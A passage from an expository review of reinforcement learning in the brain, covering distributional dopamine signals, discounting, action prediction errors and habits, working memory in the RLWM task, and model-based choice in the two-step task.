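| Pessimistic | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2 | +3 |

If the cue always brought 5 drops, all three estimates would settle at 5. The spread between them therefore distinguishes a certain 5 drops from a gamble that averages 5, which a single average can't do. The same difference matters to someone choosing between a fixed salary and a commission.

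Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for this pattern in recordings of mouse dopamine neurons from a laboratory at Harvard. The mice got one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. When the amount was 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired above their resting rate and 10 fired below it. The amount at which a neuron switched from pausing to firing was similar in two random halves of the data, so the differences between neurons weren't just noise. Most tellingly, neurons that responded more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones also switched at larger amounts, as expected from the table. In a second task, cues signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. Some neurons responded to the 50% cue almost as strongly as to the 90% cue, and others hardly more than to the 10% cue.

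These findings call for some caution. The analysis of reward size left out the first fifth of a second after the reward, when the neurons fired regardless of its size. Most mice also contributed only a few neurons, usually recorded in different sessions, so differences between neurons might reflect a mouse expecting more on one day than on another. But Dabney and colleagues found no link between a neuron's optimism and how eagerly the mouse licked, and in one mouse they recorded optimistic and pessimistic neurons at the same time.

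*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* later reported the same combination of varied predictions and lopsided errors outside the dopamine system, in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The evidence in people is less direct. Rosenberg and Eldar (2025), in *The Experience-Experience Gap*, had volunteers estimate the rewards from various options and then say which they preferred. The volunteers' preferences departed from their own estimates when the task made it easy to learn the whole spread of outcomes, but not when it made this hard. That suggests people use more than an average, but the experiment didn't measure dopamine.

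Distributional learning can at least double the performance of artificial systems, partly because it gives a neural network more to learn from. In *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, an article for a general audience, Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020) speculated that the brain may use it for the same reason. They also took the finding that the brain already uses this algorithm as a sign that AI research was on the right track, though the performance gains are a better argument for that.

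### Near and distant rewards

Dopamine neurons also differ in how steeply they discount future rewards. A neuron with a discount factor of 0.5 per second should respond equally to a cue for 1 drop in one second (1 × 0.5) and a cue for 4 drops in three seconds (4 × 0.125). A neuron with a factor of 0.9 should respond with 0.9 to the first cue and 2.9 to the second. The two neurons' responses together distinguish a small reward soon from a large one later, which neither response does alone.

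Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, trained mice to associate four odours with water after delays of 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 and about 9.4 seconds. Some dopamine neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while in others the response faded gradually as the delay grew. The discount factor averaged 0.56 per second across 50 neurons, close to Campbell and colleagues' estimate of 0.53, but it varied between neurons, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The researchers could use the pattern of responses across neurons to estimate when the water was due.

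These differences also help explain the dopamine ramps that critics of TD learning have cited. Suppose a mouse nears a reward and the value of its position rises from 4 to 5 in one step. The TD error is then 0.9 × 5 − 4 = +0.5 for a neuron with a discount factor of 0.9, but 0.5 × 5 − 4 = −1.5 for one with a discount factor of 0.5. When Masset and colleagues moved mice along a virtual corridor at a steady speed, 53 of 90 neurons ramped up and 32 ramped down. A model with a single shared value function and a different discount factor for each neuron reproduced both patterns. The model also gave every neuron its own gain and baseline, so its fit could partly reflect these extra parameters. The best evidence against this comes from the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks. Their discount factors in one task correlated with those in the other (at 0.45), though nothing in the fitting required it.

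People and other animals tend to discount hyperbolically, so a reward's value drops quickly at the start of a delay and more slowly after that. A standard TD learner discounts by the same percentage every second. But if a brain averages over neurons with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 per second, a reward loses 30% of its value over the first second of delay and only 12% of its remaining value over the sixth. This is an attractive explanation for hyperbolic discounting, but the neurons' discount factors had no relation to how the mice timed their licking, and human impatience mostly concerns delays of days and months.

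The time horizon of dopamine signals depends partly on where in the striatum they occur. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found that in rats the horizon is longest in the ventral striatum, shorter in the dorsomedial striatum and shortest in the dorsolateral striatum. In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) presented a model that learns about the sizes and delays of rewards together.

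### Errors computed from part of the evidence

All these neurons could still carry signals about the same prediction task, each with its own bias. Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, found a signal that leaves out information the mouse is using. To get water, mice had to turn a wheel to move a striped patch from the left or right of a screen to the centre. Of 40 mice, 30 learned the task, typically in about 19 days.

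Some mice learned to link each side to its own turn of the wheel, while others learned about only one side. A mouse in the second group might turn the wheel one way when it saw stripes on the left and the other way when it didn't, treating stripes on the right like a blank screen. This worked about as well, since there was never more than one patch of stripes at a time.

Suppose such a mouse gets 90% of trials right on both sides. A prediction error computed from all the information the mouse has would be the same on both sides, 0.9 when the patch appears and 0.1 when the water comes. But dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum rose for the patch on the left and hardly at all for the one on the right. After a correct choice on the right, the response to the water was large, as it would be for an unpredicted reward. The signal matched a prediction error computed only from the stripes that the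 mouse had linked to an action.

The researchers then stimulated dopamine release after wrong choices in five mice that had learned about only one side. If a burst of dopamine worked like a reward, it should have had the same effect as giving the mice water for mistakes. Water shifted their choices on every kind of trial, most of all on the side they had not learned about, whereas dopamine made them worse only on the side they had learned about. In another group, randomly suppressing dopamine in the region throughout training kept accuracy near 50%, though the mice still got faster and developed a preference for one direction.

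Liebana and colleagues could reproduce the mice's behaviour with a layered neural network trained on one overall error. To also reproduce the stimulation results, they had to give separate pathways separate errors. The evidence for separate errors comes from only a few animals, but it is hard to reconcile with a single error signal broadcast to every pathway. If the signal were the same everywhere, the mice should have learned from the artificial burst about whatever they had just relied on, including the absence of stripes.

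### Error or learning rate?

The delta rule multiplies the prediction error by a learning rate, so a signal that makes an animal learn more could be either one. Stimulation can in principle distinguish them. Suppose a mouse expects 6 drops, gets 6, and receives a burst of extra dopamine. Its estimate should rise if dopamine is the error, but stay the same if dopamine is the learning rate, because the error being multiplied is zero. If the mouse gets fewer drops than it expected, its estimate should fall less if the extra dopamine adds a positive error, and more if it raises the learning rate.

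Several findings support the view that dopamine adjusts the learning rate instead of carrying a signed error. In one foraging experiment, thirsty mice roamed an arena about two metres across with six water sources, and within tens of minutes they were dividing their visits according to how often each source gave water. A model reproduced this behaviour with a learning rate that applied to all six sources and changed over time. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core followed that learning rate, but dopamine in the dorsomedial striatum did not. Raising or lowering accumbens dopamine changed learning by about as much as the model predicted. Other researchers, who matched artificial dopamine bursts to the size of natural ones, had earlier also concluded that dopamine adjusts the learning rate.

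Two studies of the same part of the brain provide contrary evidence. In *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, Mah, Golden and Constantinople (2024) studied rats that learned faster when the situation was more uncertain, and found that dopamine release in the accumbens core did not differ with the learning rate. In *Dopaminergic reward signals shape foraging decisions through learned value expectations*, Kingsbury, May and Uchida (2026) had mice decide when to leave a patch that supplied water, and found that dopamine in the ventral striatum behaved like a TD error.

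It is too early to choose between the two accounts. In an unfamiliar place, prediction errors are large and a sensible learner also has a high learning rate, so recordings alone will often fit both. The tasks also differ considerably, and an animal searching among six sources may not use dopamine exactly as one deciding when to leave a single patch does.

A single number therefore does not describe the whole dopamine system. Most of these cases require only a fairly modest change to the theory, replacing one reward prediction error with several. Dudhabhate and Costa think a different theory is needed to explain other results, including the prediction errors about neutral events that Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) reported in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*. A signal at the back of the striatum differs even more from the classic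 account, because it seems unrelated to how good anything is.

### What makes an action a habit

In everyday speech a habit is anything a person does regularly, but psychologists use a narrower definition based on a test called outcome devaluation. Suppose the woman who walks to the café every day goes for its soup, and one evening the soup makes her ill. If she goes to the canteen at noon the next day instead, her walk to the café was goal-directed, because she was doing it for the soup. If she still walks to the café, it was a habit.

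*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a laboratory version. Mice learned to press a lever for one flavour of a liquid food. Before the test, they had 45 minutes to fill up on either that flavour or another one. Pressing the lever during the test produced no food, because a mouse that tasted the unwanted food would learn on the spot that pressing was no longer worthwhile. A mouse with a habit would press just as much after filling up on the flavour it had worked for. Mice with limited training pressed less, so their pressing was goal-directed.

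Researchers often equate habits with *model-free* learning, in which an animal chooses by stored values. In *model-based* learning, it instead works out the consequences of an action from a model of the world. Habits and model-free choices look alike in the devaluation test because neither adjusts immediately when the reward loses its value. If a hungry mouse has learned that pressing a lever is worth 8, filling its stomach doesn't change that stored value. The value changes only after the mouse presses again and gets food it doesn't want.

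But a stored value is still a record of reward, while a habit may be only a record of what the animal did. Habit strength can follow the delta rule too, with the action in place of the reward:

new habit strength = old strength + learning rate × (action − old strength)

Here "action" is 1 if the animal took the action in that situation and 0 if it didn't. The difference in brackets is the *action prediction error*, which doesn't include reward. For a mouse that always turns left after a certain sound, with a starting strength of 0 and a learning rate of 0.25, the error is 1 the first time, 0.75 the second and 0.56 the third.

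Stored values and habit strengths can favour different choices. Suppose the café closes for two months of building work, and the woman eats at the canteen, which she likes less. When the café reopens, its stored value is still higher than the canteen's because nothing has lowered it, but her habit of going to the canteen is now stronger because she has gone there forty times in a row.

### A dopamine signal for actions

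Theorists had proposed that the brain might learn both values and habit strengths, with a separate dopamine signal for each. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues tested this in mice in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025). A mouse put its nose into a central port and heard a rapid series of overlapping tones. One side port gave water if most of the tones were low, and the other gave water if most were high. The researchers focused on the rearmost part of the striatum, called the tail.

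They first showed that the tail of the striatum matters for this task. Mice in which they destroyed this region before training learned more slowly and never did as well as healthy mice. Removing only the dopamine neurons that project there had a similar effect and did not slow the mice's movements. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in changing connections between neurons disrupted learning but did not affect trained mice, which suggests that the region has a role in learning as well as in performance.

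Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the mouse turned away from the side of the brain being recorded, for instance to the left when the sensor was in the right hemisphere. This happened even when the mouse was wandering around an open box with no task. Dopamine in the tail didn't respond to the sounds themselves and hardly responded to water, whereas dopamine in the ventral striatum responded strongly to water.

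To distinguish an action prediction error from a plain movement signal, Greenstreet and colleagues tested whether the response depended on how predictable the movement was. The response shrank as the mice learned which way to go after each sound, and changes in speed or turning angle accounted for only a small part of the decline. It was also smaller when the mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the response to the same turn grew again. The response did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected, or when the value of the action changed. Dopamine in the ventral striatum did change with both, as a reward prediction error should.

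To test whether the signal drives learning, the researchers stimulated dopamine release in the tail as the mouse left the central port. Over the session, mice came to favour the turn paired with stimulation. Their choices on the stimulated trials were unaffected, so the dopamine wasn't directly causing the turn. Stimulation after the choice, when the outcome arrived, had no effect. The mice also didn't seek out or avoid a place where they received stimulation, which is its clearest difference from a reward. When dopamine responses varied naturally, a mouse was more likely to repeat its choice after a larger response, and it followed a more similar path to the port.

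The researchers excluded eight mice whose recordings showed responses to reward, reasoning that the sensors must have missed the tail, and they used imaging to check the position in six of them. This is defensible, because the region just in front of the tail does respond to reward. But it means that the mice in the sample were selected partly for lacking a reward response. The stimulation results don't have this problem, and I think they are stronger evidence.

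Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum responds to threats such as a puff of air or a loud noise. Greenstreet and colleagues saw such responses in the same mice, and suggest that two populations of dopamine neurons may share the region. Until someone records the two populations separately, we can say only that action prediction errors are part of the dopamine signal there.

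### Copying what reward has found

A learner with only action prediction errors would never master the sound task. At first the mouse turns left or right at random after a low sound. Each turn makes the mouse more likely to turn the same way after that sound, whether or not water follows, so nothing favours the correct side. When Greenstreet and colleagues simulated such a learner, its accuracy stayed at chance.

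Adding a reward learner changes this. Suppose reward prediction errors have taught the mouse to turn left after 80% of low sounds. The habit strength for "left" then rises towards 0.8 and the strength for "right" falls towards 0.2, which makes the mouse more likely to turn left after the next low sound. The habit system contributes more as the choices become more consistent. In the simulations, the two systems together learned no faster than the reward learner alone at first, but did better once the choices had become consistent. Similarly, healthy mice came to outperform mice without a working tail of the striatum.

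The model also allowed the reward-trained actor's connections to fade when reward prediction errors were small, as they are once the task's outcomes are predictable. Control then passed gradually to the habit system, without a separate mechanism to choose between them. If mice work this way, silencing the tail should have little effect early in training and a large effect later. The researchers tested this by briefly silencing the tail's output neurons at different stages of training. As predicted, they found no significant effect early on, and a consistent effect appeared only after the mice were getting more than about 65% of trials right.

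This system makes behavior more stable, because a few unlucky trials lower a stored value but don't change the strength of a habit. In monkeys, links between objects and eye movements that depend on the corresponding region, the tail of the caudate nucleus, last more than 100 days without reward. The drawback is that the system learns whatever the animal does consistently, so if reward learning has settled on a second-best option, repetition will entrench it as firmly as it would the best one.

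This would explain why habits survive devaluation, since changing the food's value doesn't directly affect a record of past actions. But Greenstreet and colleagues draw that link from earlier models of habit. Their own experiments show a signal that strengthens repeated responses to a sound, and leave open whether those responses would survive devaluation.

### Habits in people

Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to produce habits in human volunteers. In the best-known success, Tricomi and colleagues had people press keys for two snacks, for either one day or three, and then eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the group with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while the group with three days carried on. Three later studies did not find this difference. In two of them, most people in both groups carried on pressing, and the researchers concluded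 that the task creates habits within a day.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The evaluation of devaluation* that many of those people simply still wanted the snack, because they could save it for later or had stopped eating before they were full. The researchers repeated the experiment with 107 students, using money instead of food, and devalued one outcome by making it cost money. Three days of training produced no more habitual responding than one, and most people now adjusted their responses. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. In the earlier data, too, people looked more "habitual" if devaluation had worked less well on them. This is a general weakness of the test, because anyone who keeps pressing, for whatever reason, is classed as acting out of habit.

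A different test produced the same result. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three experiments in which pressing a key first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. People with three days of extra training reduced their key presses as much as people with less training.

Despite these failures, people probably do form habits but usually override them when they have time to think. When an experimenter forces them to respond very quickly, they often make the old, practised response, though the same people respond correctly when they have more time. Work on human memory and choice also points to a slow learning process that doesn't depend on outcomes, which is roughly what the rule for habit strength describes.

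None of this evidence shows that dopamine trains human habits through action prediction errors. The devaluation experiments measured key presses, not dopamine. In monkeys, dopamine neurons that project to the caudate tail are active before eye movements to the opposite side, and their activity does not vary with differences in reward. This is suggestive, but the original researchers interpreted the activity as a response to what the monkey saw. A convincing test in humans would have to measure rapid changes in dopamine in the matching part of the striatum while someone practises a response. The signal should shrink as the response becomes predictable, return when a new cue requires the same movement, and stay the same when the payment changes. It should also predict which people keep responding, under time pressure, after the outcome has lost its value.

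## Working memory in human reward learning

Volunteers in a learning experiment rarely need a habit or a slowly built estimate of value to do well. If a key earned a point ten seconds ago, they can remember this and press it again. Working memory, the small, quickly fading store of information held in mind for immediate use, can therefore produce the same improvement as a delta rule with a high learning rate. A researcher who fits only the delta rule to people's choices will then attribute improvement that came from working memory to prediction errors.

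### Two pictures or six

In 2012 Anne Collins and the computational neuroscientist Michael Frank introduced a task called RLWM (for reinforcement learning and working memory) to separate the two. In each block a person sees a new set of pictures, such as a cat, a cow and an elephant, one at a time in mixed order. The person has to find by trial and error which of three keys is correct for each picture. Participants know that the feedback is always truthful and that the correct key never changes within a block. Each picture usually comes up 10 to 15 times. The number of pictures varies from block to block, typically from two to six.

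People are nearly perfect with two pictures once they have found the right keys, but with six their accuracy climbs gradually, and up to ten other trials can come between one presentation of the cat and the next. A delta-rule learner wouldn't show this difference, because it keeps a separate estimate for each combination of picture and key. Ten presentations of the cat have the same effect on it whether the block contains one other picture or five. Working memory holds only a few items and loses them as others arrive. The gap in accuracy between small and large sets therefore shows how much working memory contributes, and what people still learn when a set is too large reveals a slower process.

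Researchers model the task as a mixture of the two:

choice = ρ × working-memory policy + (1 − ρ) × slow policy

Each policy gives a probability for each key, and ρ is the weight on working memory. Suppose someone can hold three pictures in mind and gives working memory a weight of 0.9 when all the pictures fit. With two pictures ρ is 0.9, but with six it drops to 0.9 × 3/6 = 0.45. In the model, working memory stores a correct answer perfectly after one trial, but the memory fades a little on every trial that shows something else. The slow policy changes gradually and doesn't fade.

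For more than a decade, Collins and others took the slow process to be reinforcement learning driven by reward prediction errors.

### Errors that people repeat

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, tested that assumption on seven datasets from 594 people, including children, students and patients with schizophrenia. She looked at which mistakes people made. Each picture has two wrong keys, and someone who learns from mistakes should avoid the one that has failed more often. A delta-rule learner does this, because every unrewarded press lowers its estimate for that key.

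People avoided their past errors when a set had two or three pictures, but largely failed to when it had six. In four of the five datasets that included sets of six, their mistakes in those sets seemed not to depend on what had failed before. In two datasets, people even tended to repeat their mistakes in large sets late in learning. Random guessing can't explain this, because enough guessing to hide the avoidance would also have made people much less accurate than they were.

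Collins tested a slow learner that learns only from success, but this wasn't enough to explain people's choices. Working memory still guides some of the choices with six pictures and steers people away from past errors, so the slow process has to cancel that out by pulling them back towards the keys that failed. The best-fitting slow process strengthened whichever key the person had pressed, right or wrong. Combined with working memory, it fitted better than every version with reinforcement learning in the six datasets that used the standard task. It also fitted better in the seventh, where feedback was misleading on 8% or 23% of trials and people had more reason to average over many outcomes.

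This rule is the same as the one for habit strength, which learns from action prediction errors, except that it updates only the key the person pressed. Collins bases her argument on key presses, not on dopamine. Her term "habit-like" describes how the process learns. None of the experiments included a devaluation test, so they don't show that the process meets the usual definition of a habit.

### How repetition settles on the right key

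Suppose the correct key for the cat is C, everything starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.1. Each press then moves that key's habit strength a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. Someone presses A twice, which is wrong, and then presses C.

| Presses so far | Habit strength of A | Habit strength of C | Delta-rule value of A | Delta-rule value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A once | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
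| A twice | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A twice, C once | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| A twice, C twice | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| A twice, C three times | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |

After the first correct press, habit still favours the wrong key, A. Collins's model turns habit strengths into choices with a steep rule that magnifies small differences, so a person relying on habit alone would press A about 90% of the time and the correct key, C, only about 9%. But if the person's working memory that C was right is intact, they press C about 91% of the time when ρ, the weight on working memory, is 0.9, and about 50% of the time when ρ is 0.45. Each press of C strengthens the habit of pressing it. After two more, that habit is stronger than the habit of pressing A, and from then on habit favours the correct key even if the memory fades.

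As in the model of mouse habits, another process must guide the habit to the right choice. Collins simulated a choice between two options that were rewarded with different probabilities. The habit alone performed at chance, however good the better option was. When a crude memory of the last result from each option was given half the weight, the habit came to prefer the better one, much as a reinforcement learner would. Many standard experiments offer only two options, which makes this combination very hard to tell apart from a reinforcement learner, because avoiding the one possible error means repeating the correct choice. Using three keys helps distinguish them, because a person who errs can either repeat an earlier mistake or make a new one.

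The table simplifies the model in two ways. In Collins's version, every strength starts at one third, and errors count for less than correct presses, by an amount that differs between people. If an error counted a third as much as a correct press, two errors would add less to A than one correct press adds to C. Outcomes therefore have some effect on the process, but an error never weakens a key, whereas a negative prediction error would.

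### Dopamine and the two processes

Most earlier studies of dopamine and human learning couldn't separate effects on working memory from effects on reinforcement learning. Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*. They gave the RLWM task, with two to five pictures, to 100 healthy adults in the Netherlands. In separate sessions, the volunteers took a placebo, methylphenidate or sulpiride. Methylphenidate slows the removal of dopamine and noradrenaline, while sulpiride blocks the D2 dopamine receptor. A PET scan also measured how fast each person's striatum could make dopamine.

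People who made dopamine faster were more accurate. Methylphenidate raised accuracy and sulpiride lowered it. To find out which process had changed, the researchers fitted a model that combines working memory and slow reinforcement learning to each person's choices, then compared the fitted parameters. Because making several comparisons increases the chance of a false positive, they corrected the p-values for the number of tests. The usual standard for significance is a corrected p-value below 0.05.

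| Comparison | Effect in the model | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Faster dopamine synthesis, all sessions | More reliance on working memory | 0.009 |
| Faster dopamine synthesis, placebo session only | More reliance on working memory | 0.087 |
| Sulpiride against placebo | Less reliance on working memory | 0.018 |
| Methylphenidate, in people with faster synthesis | Faster slow learning | 0.096 |

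After the correction, most of the evidence on working memory still holds, but the evidence on slow learning does not. On average across participants, methylphenidate changed neither reliance on working memory nor the slow learning rate. Each earlier correct answer to a picture did improve later accuracy more on methylphenidate than on placebo, which favours an effect on slow learning and doesn't depend on the mixture model. Still, the paper's case that dopamine enhances slow learning is clearly weaker than its case on working memory.

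The sulpiride result is also hard to interpret. Dopamine neurons have D2 receptors that limit how much dopamine they release, so blocking these receptors with sulpiride can increase dopamine signalling instead of reducing it. The group had found signs of such an increase in an earlier experiment with the same dose. The drop in reliance on working memory therefore doesn't show that people with less dopamine remember less.

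The study does show that a model without working memory can be very misleading. Westbrook and colleagues estimate that the slow learning rate in such a model would have to be at least ten times higher to match how fast people learned, and would have to differ between set sizes.

Collins is an author of both papers, but the drug study's model has no habit component. Even so, the model's slow "reinforcement learning" could probably be Collins's habit-like process in the learning blocks. Someone who has answered a picture correctly five times has both pressed that key and been rewarded for it five times, so a drug that increases the benefit of each correct answer could be acting on either kind of learning.

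In a surprise test after the learning blocks, volunteers saw pairs of pictures from different blocks and had to choose the one that had earned more points. They did better than chance, and better still when the difference in points was large. Habits of pressing particular keys are unlikely to explain this, since every picture had come up equally often. People must also have slowly learned something about reward.

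But remembering that the cat brought good rewards is different from knowing which key to press for it. In actor–critic terms, the test examines the critic, and the actor could still be a habit. Westbrook and colleagues gave both the same learning rate in their model, so the model's fit can't show whether the actor is a habit. Methylphenidate didn't make people more accurate in the surprise test, which would make sense if the drug had strengthened habits and not values, though this null result is weak evidence. A habit-like process could explain how people slowly learned which keys to press in this study, but not everything they slowly learned.

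The same test also suggested that people value rewards less when earning them takes more mental effort. People rated pictures from larger sets as less rewarding than pictures from smaller sets that had earned the same points, and this bias was smaller on methylphenidate.

### Learning what to remember

Dopamine may also train working memory. Working memory has room for only a few items, so a person has to select what to store. In a model that Randall O'Reilly and Frank published in 2006, the basal ganglia make this selection by acting as a gate to the prefrontal cortex. When the gate opens, new information replaces what the prefrontal cortex was holding, and while it stays shut, the old information is protected from distraction. Opening the gate is an action, much like pressing a key, so dopamine can reinforce it in the same way.

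Suppose a new employee is walking to the canteen when a colleague mentions that the curry is good today, while a radio plays in the background. If she happens to keep the remark in mind, she orders the curry and enjoys it, and the resulting burst of dopamine strengthens the connections that opened the gate to working memory for the remark. Keeping the song in mind brings no reward, so after enough lunches the gate opens for tips about food but not for songs.

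This complicates Collins's conclusion. Even if people choose keys by memory and habit, they may have learned from reward prediction errors, long before the experiment, that pictures and feedback are worth holding in mind. Westbrook and colleagues similarly suggest that people who make more dopamine may have learned to rely on working memory in general. They also speculate that sulpiride makes the gate open too easily, so that each new picture pushes out earlier ones. This would fit their finding that accuracy fell more steeply with delay on sulpiride, but that effect was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the experiment didn't measure gating directly.

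What a person holds in mind may in turn affect what a reward reinforces. In *Working memory as a representational template for reinforcement learning*, Shibata, Klar and colleagues (2024) had volunteers press left or right for coloured shapes and, after each choice, recall either one feature of the shape or the whole object. Under simple rules such as "red means left", rewards guided the next choice better when the memory test was also about single features. However, overall accuracy didn't improve, and recalling whole objects didn't help with rules about whole objects.

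### When a remembered reward is no surprise

Working memory could also interfere with slow learning by changing the prediction error. Suppose the slow estimate for the cat's correct key is 0.2, and the person clearly remembers that this key won last time. A slow process that uses only its own estimate has an error of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 when the reward comes. If the expectation is instead an equal mix of the slow estimate and the remembered result, it is 0.6 and the error is 0.4, so the slow process learns half as much from the same reward.

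In *Within- and across-trial dynamics of human EEG reveal cooperative interplay*, Collins and Frank (2018) looked for this effect in 40 people who did the RLWM task while electrodes recorded voltages on their scalps. The researchers used a mixture model to estimate each person's slowly learned values and prediction errors on every trial, then searched for voltage patterns that varied with these estimates. A pattern related to slowly learned value appeared about 230 milliseconds after the picture, and one related to the number of pictures peaked at about 600 milliseconds. Feedback produced another pattern that varied with the prediction error.

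When the pattern for the number of pictures was stronger than usual, suggesting that memory was overstretched, the error signal after feedback was larger, even among trials with the same number of pictures. When the value pattern was stronger, the error signal was smaller, as it should be if the brain subtracts expectation from reward, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.045).

A rival explanation is that working memory simply suppresses slow learning. If so, the estimates that slow learning produces would stay low in small sets, and the errors would stay large for longer. Collins and Frank instead found that the error signals shrank faster in small sets than in large ones. They call the relationship cooperative because memory contributes to the expectation, although in this task the cooperation slows learning.

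EEG can't isolate activity in the striatum, so it can't rule out a purer error signal there. But Collins and other colleagues had already found, using functional MRI with this task, that error signals in the striatum were also weaker when there was less to remember.

If easy learning leaves only a weak trace in the slow learning system, it shouldn't last. In a 2018 experiment by Collins, people learned sets of three pictures better than sets of six, but later remembered the sets of three worse. In 2023 Rachel Rac-Lubashevsky and colleagues tested five set sizes and found that the ranking reversed completely between learning and retention, so people best remembered the sets that had been hardest to learn.

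### The case for a slow value learner

Defenders of reinforcement learning have answered Collins mainly by citing that reversal. A habit grows with each key press, and people press the correct key more often in small sets, so the habit account predicts that they will remember small sets better.

Hitchcock, Kim and Frank (2025), in *How Working Memory and Reinforcement Learning Interact When Avoiding Punishment*, tested this using an earlier version of Collins's paper. Their 275 online volunteers learned sets of one to five pictures. For each picture, one key brought a reward, one did nothing and one brought a punishment. After seeing every picture five times, the volunteers took a surprise test without feedback. They then saw every picture five more times and took a second test. By each test, they had seen too many other pictures to rely on working memory.

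In the first test, people did best on pictures from medium-sized sets and worse on those from the smallest and largest. In the second, set size hardly mattered. A model with slow reinforcement learning, which weakened when working memory was available, reproduced the general shape of both results, though it understated the peak in the first. A version that replaced reinforcement learning with Collins's habit-like process still matched accuracy in the learning blocks but wrongly predicted that test performance would fall steadily as sets got larger. This version also scored 893 points worse on the Akaike criterion, a large difference for the whole group but an average of only about 3 points per person, so its wrong prediction is more persuasive evidence against it.

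The reply is good because Collins fitted her models only to learning blocks, where working memory dominates. But its results also support much of her case. During learning, people who missed the rewarded key tended to avoid the punished one, but this preference had almost disappeared in the tests. The slow learner in the best model learned so little from negative errors that removing this ability improved the penalised fit. Both sides agree that the slow process barely learns to avoid mistakes. They disagree about whether a mistake strengthens the key or leaves it roughly unchanged, and about whether unexpected successes count for more.

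Hitchcock and colleagues also disagree with the EEG study about how memory weakens slow learning. A model in which working memory lowers the slow learning rate fit their data better than one in which it shrinks the prediction error. The effect varied widely between people, and those with the least interference also retained well whatever they had learned easily.

In *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning*, Bera, Fengler and colleagues (2026) modelled how quickly people respond as well as what they choose, which provides a different kind of evidence for a slow value learner. People can answer quickly from working memory from the second presentation on, while slowly learned values should speed up responses gradually. In 87 healthy volunteers, the estimated slow learning rate was 0.0073. At that rate, ten rewards raise a value estimate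 only from 0.33 to 0.38, but the model's choice rule is steep enough for this difference to affect choices. When the researchers set the rate to zero, the simulated responses were too slow and their accuracy no longer matched people's.

The values estimated from the learning blocks also predicted choices in a later test that was not used to fit the model. Predicted accuracy was about 2 percentage points too low on average, compared with 5 points too high for a model fitted to choices alone. Using the same method, the researchers also found slower value learning in patients with schizophrenia, whose difficulties on this task earlier studies had attributed to working memory. Antipsychotic drugs that block dopamine could be partly responsible for the slower learning.

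However, Bera and colleagues didn't compare their slow learner with a habit. Habit strengths also grow with practice and could speed up responses in a similar way. In the study's later test, as in the drug study's, participants had to say which picture had earned more, not which key to press. The results support the view that people slowly learn how rewarding things are, but they don't show that people use these values to choose keys.

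People may well have all three processes. Collins tried a model that combined working memory, habit and reinforcement learning. It reproduced the errors people repeat while learning, but it fitted the learning blocks less well than a model with only working memory and habit. She doesn't rule it out, though. Such a model could explain both the repeated errors and what people remember in later tests, which neither two-process model has yet done.

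## Planning, world models and memory for events

Working memory, habit and slow value learning all depend on what happened the last time a person made the same choice, but people can also act on new information. Suppose a colleague tells the woman who has lunch at the café that its cook now works at the canteen. If her choice were model-free, she would rely on stored values and keep going to the café until she had had several bad lunches there. If she goes to the canteen that day, her choice is model-based. She has used a world model, her knowledge of what leads to what and how good each outcome is, to work out a value she never learned from experience.

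Planning of this kind quickly becomes harder as the number of steps grows. With two options at every step, someone who looks ten steps ahead has 1,024 sequences to compare. Stored values need no search, but they go out of date. Theorists therefore expected the brain to use both planning and stored values, and they needed an experiment in which the two lead to different choices.

### One trial of the two-step task

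In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) gave 17 adults a task with two choices per trial. The first was between two Tibetan characters, which we can call left and right. Left led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30%, and right did the reverse. Each screen offered two more characters, each with its own chance of winning money. Those four chances drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants had to keep learning them, while the odds of reaching each screen stayed the same.

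Suppose someone puts the chance of winning at 0.5 for every option and has a learning rate of 0.5. They choose left, land on the blue screen, which is the rare result, pick a character there and win.

A model-free learner credits the choice that came before the reward. The value of left rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and right stays at 0.5, so the learner will probably choose left again. A model-based learner credits the character on the blue screen, which is now worth 0.75, and then works out which first choice is more likely to lead back to it:

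left = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

right = 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675

This learner will probably switch to right, although it was left that had just come before a win. The two strategies disagree only after rare transitions:

| First choice led to | Outcome | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its usual screen | Win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Its usual screen | No win | Switch | Switch |
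| The other screen | Win | Repeat | Switch |
| The other screen | No win | Switch | Repeat |

Over 201 trials, the participants used both model-free and model-based learning. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but how much more depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. A weighted mixture best described their choices, with a median weight of 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones. Participants varied a lot, with 14 of the 17 showing a clear effect of reinforcement and ten showing a clear sign of planning.

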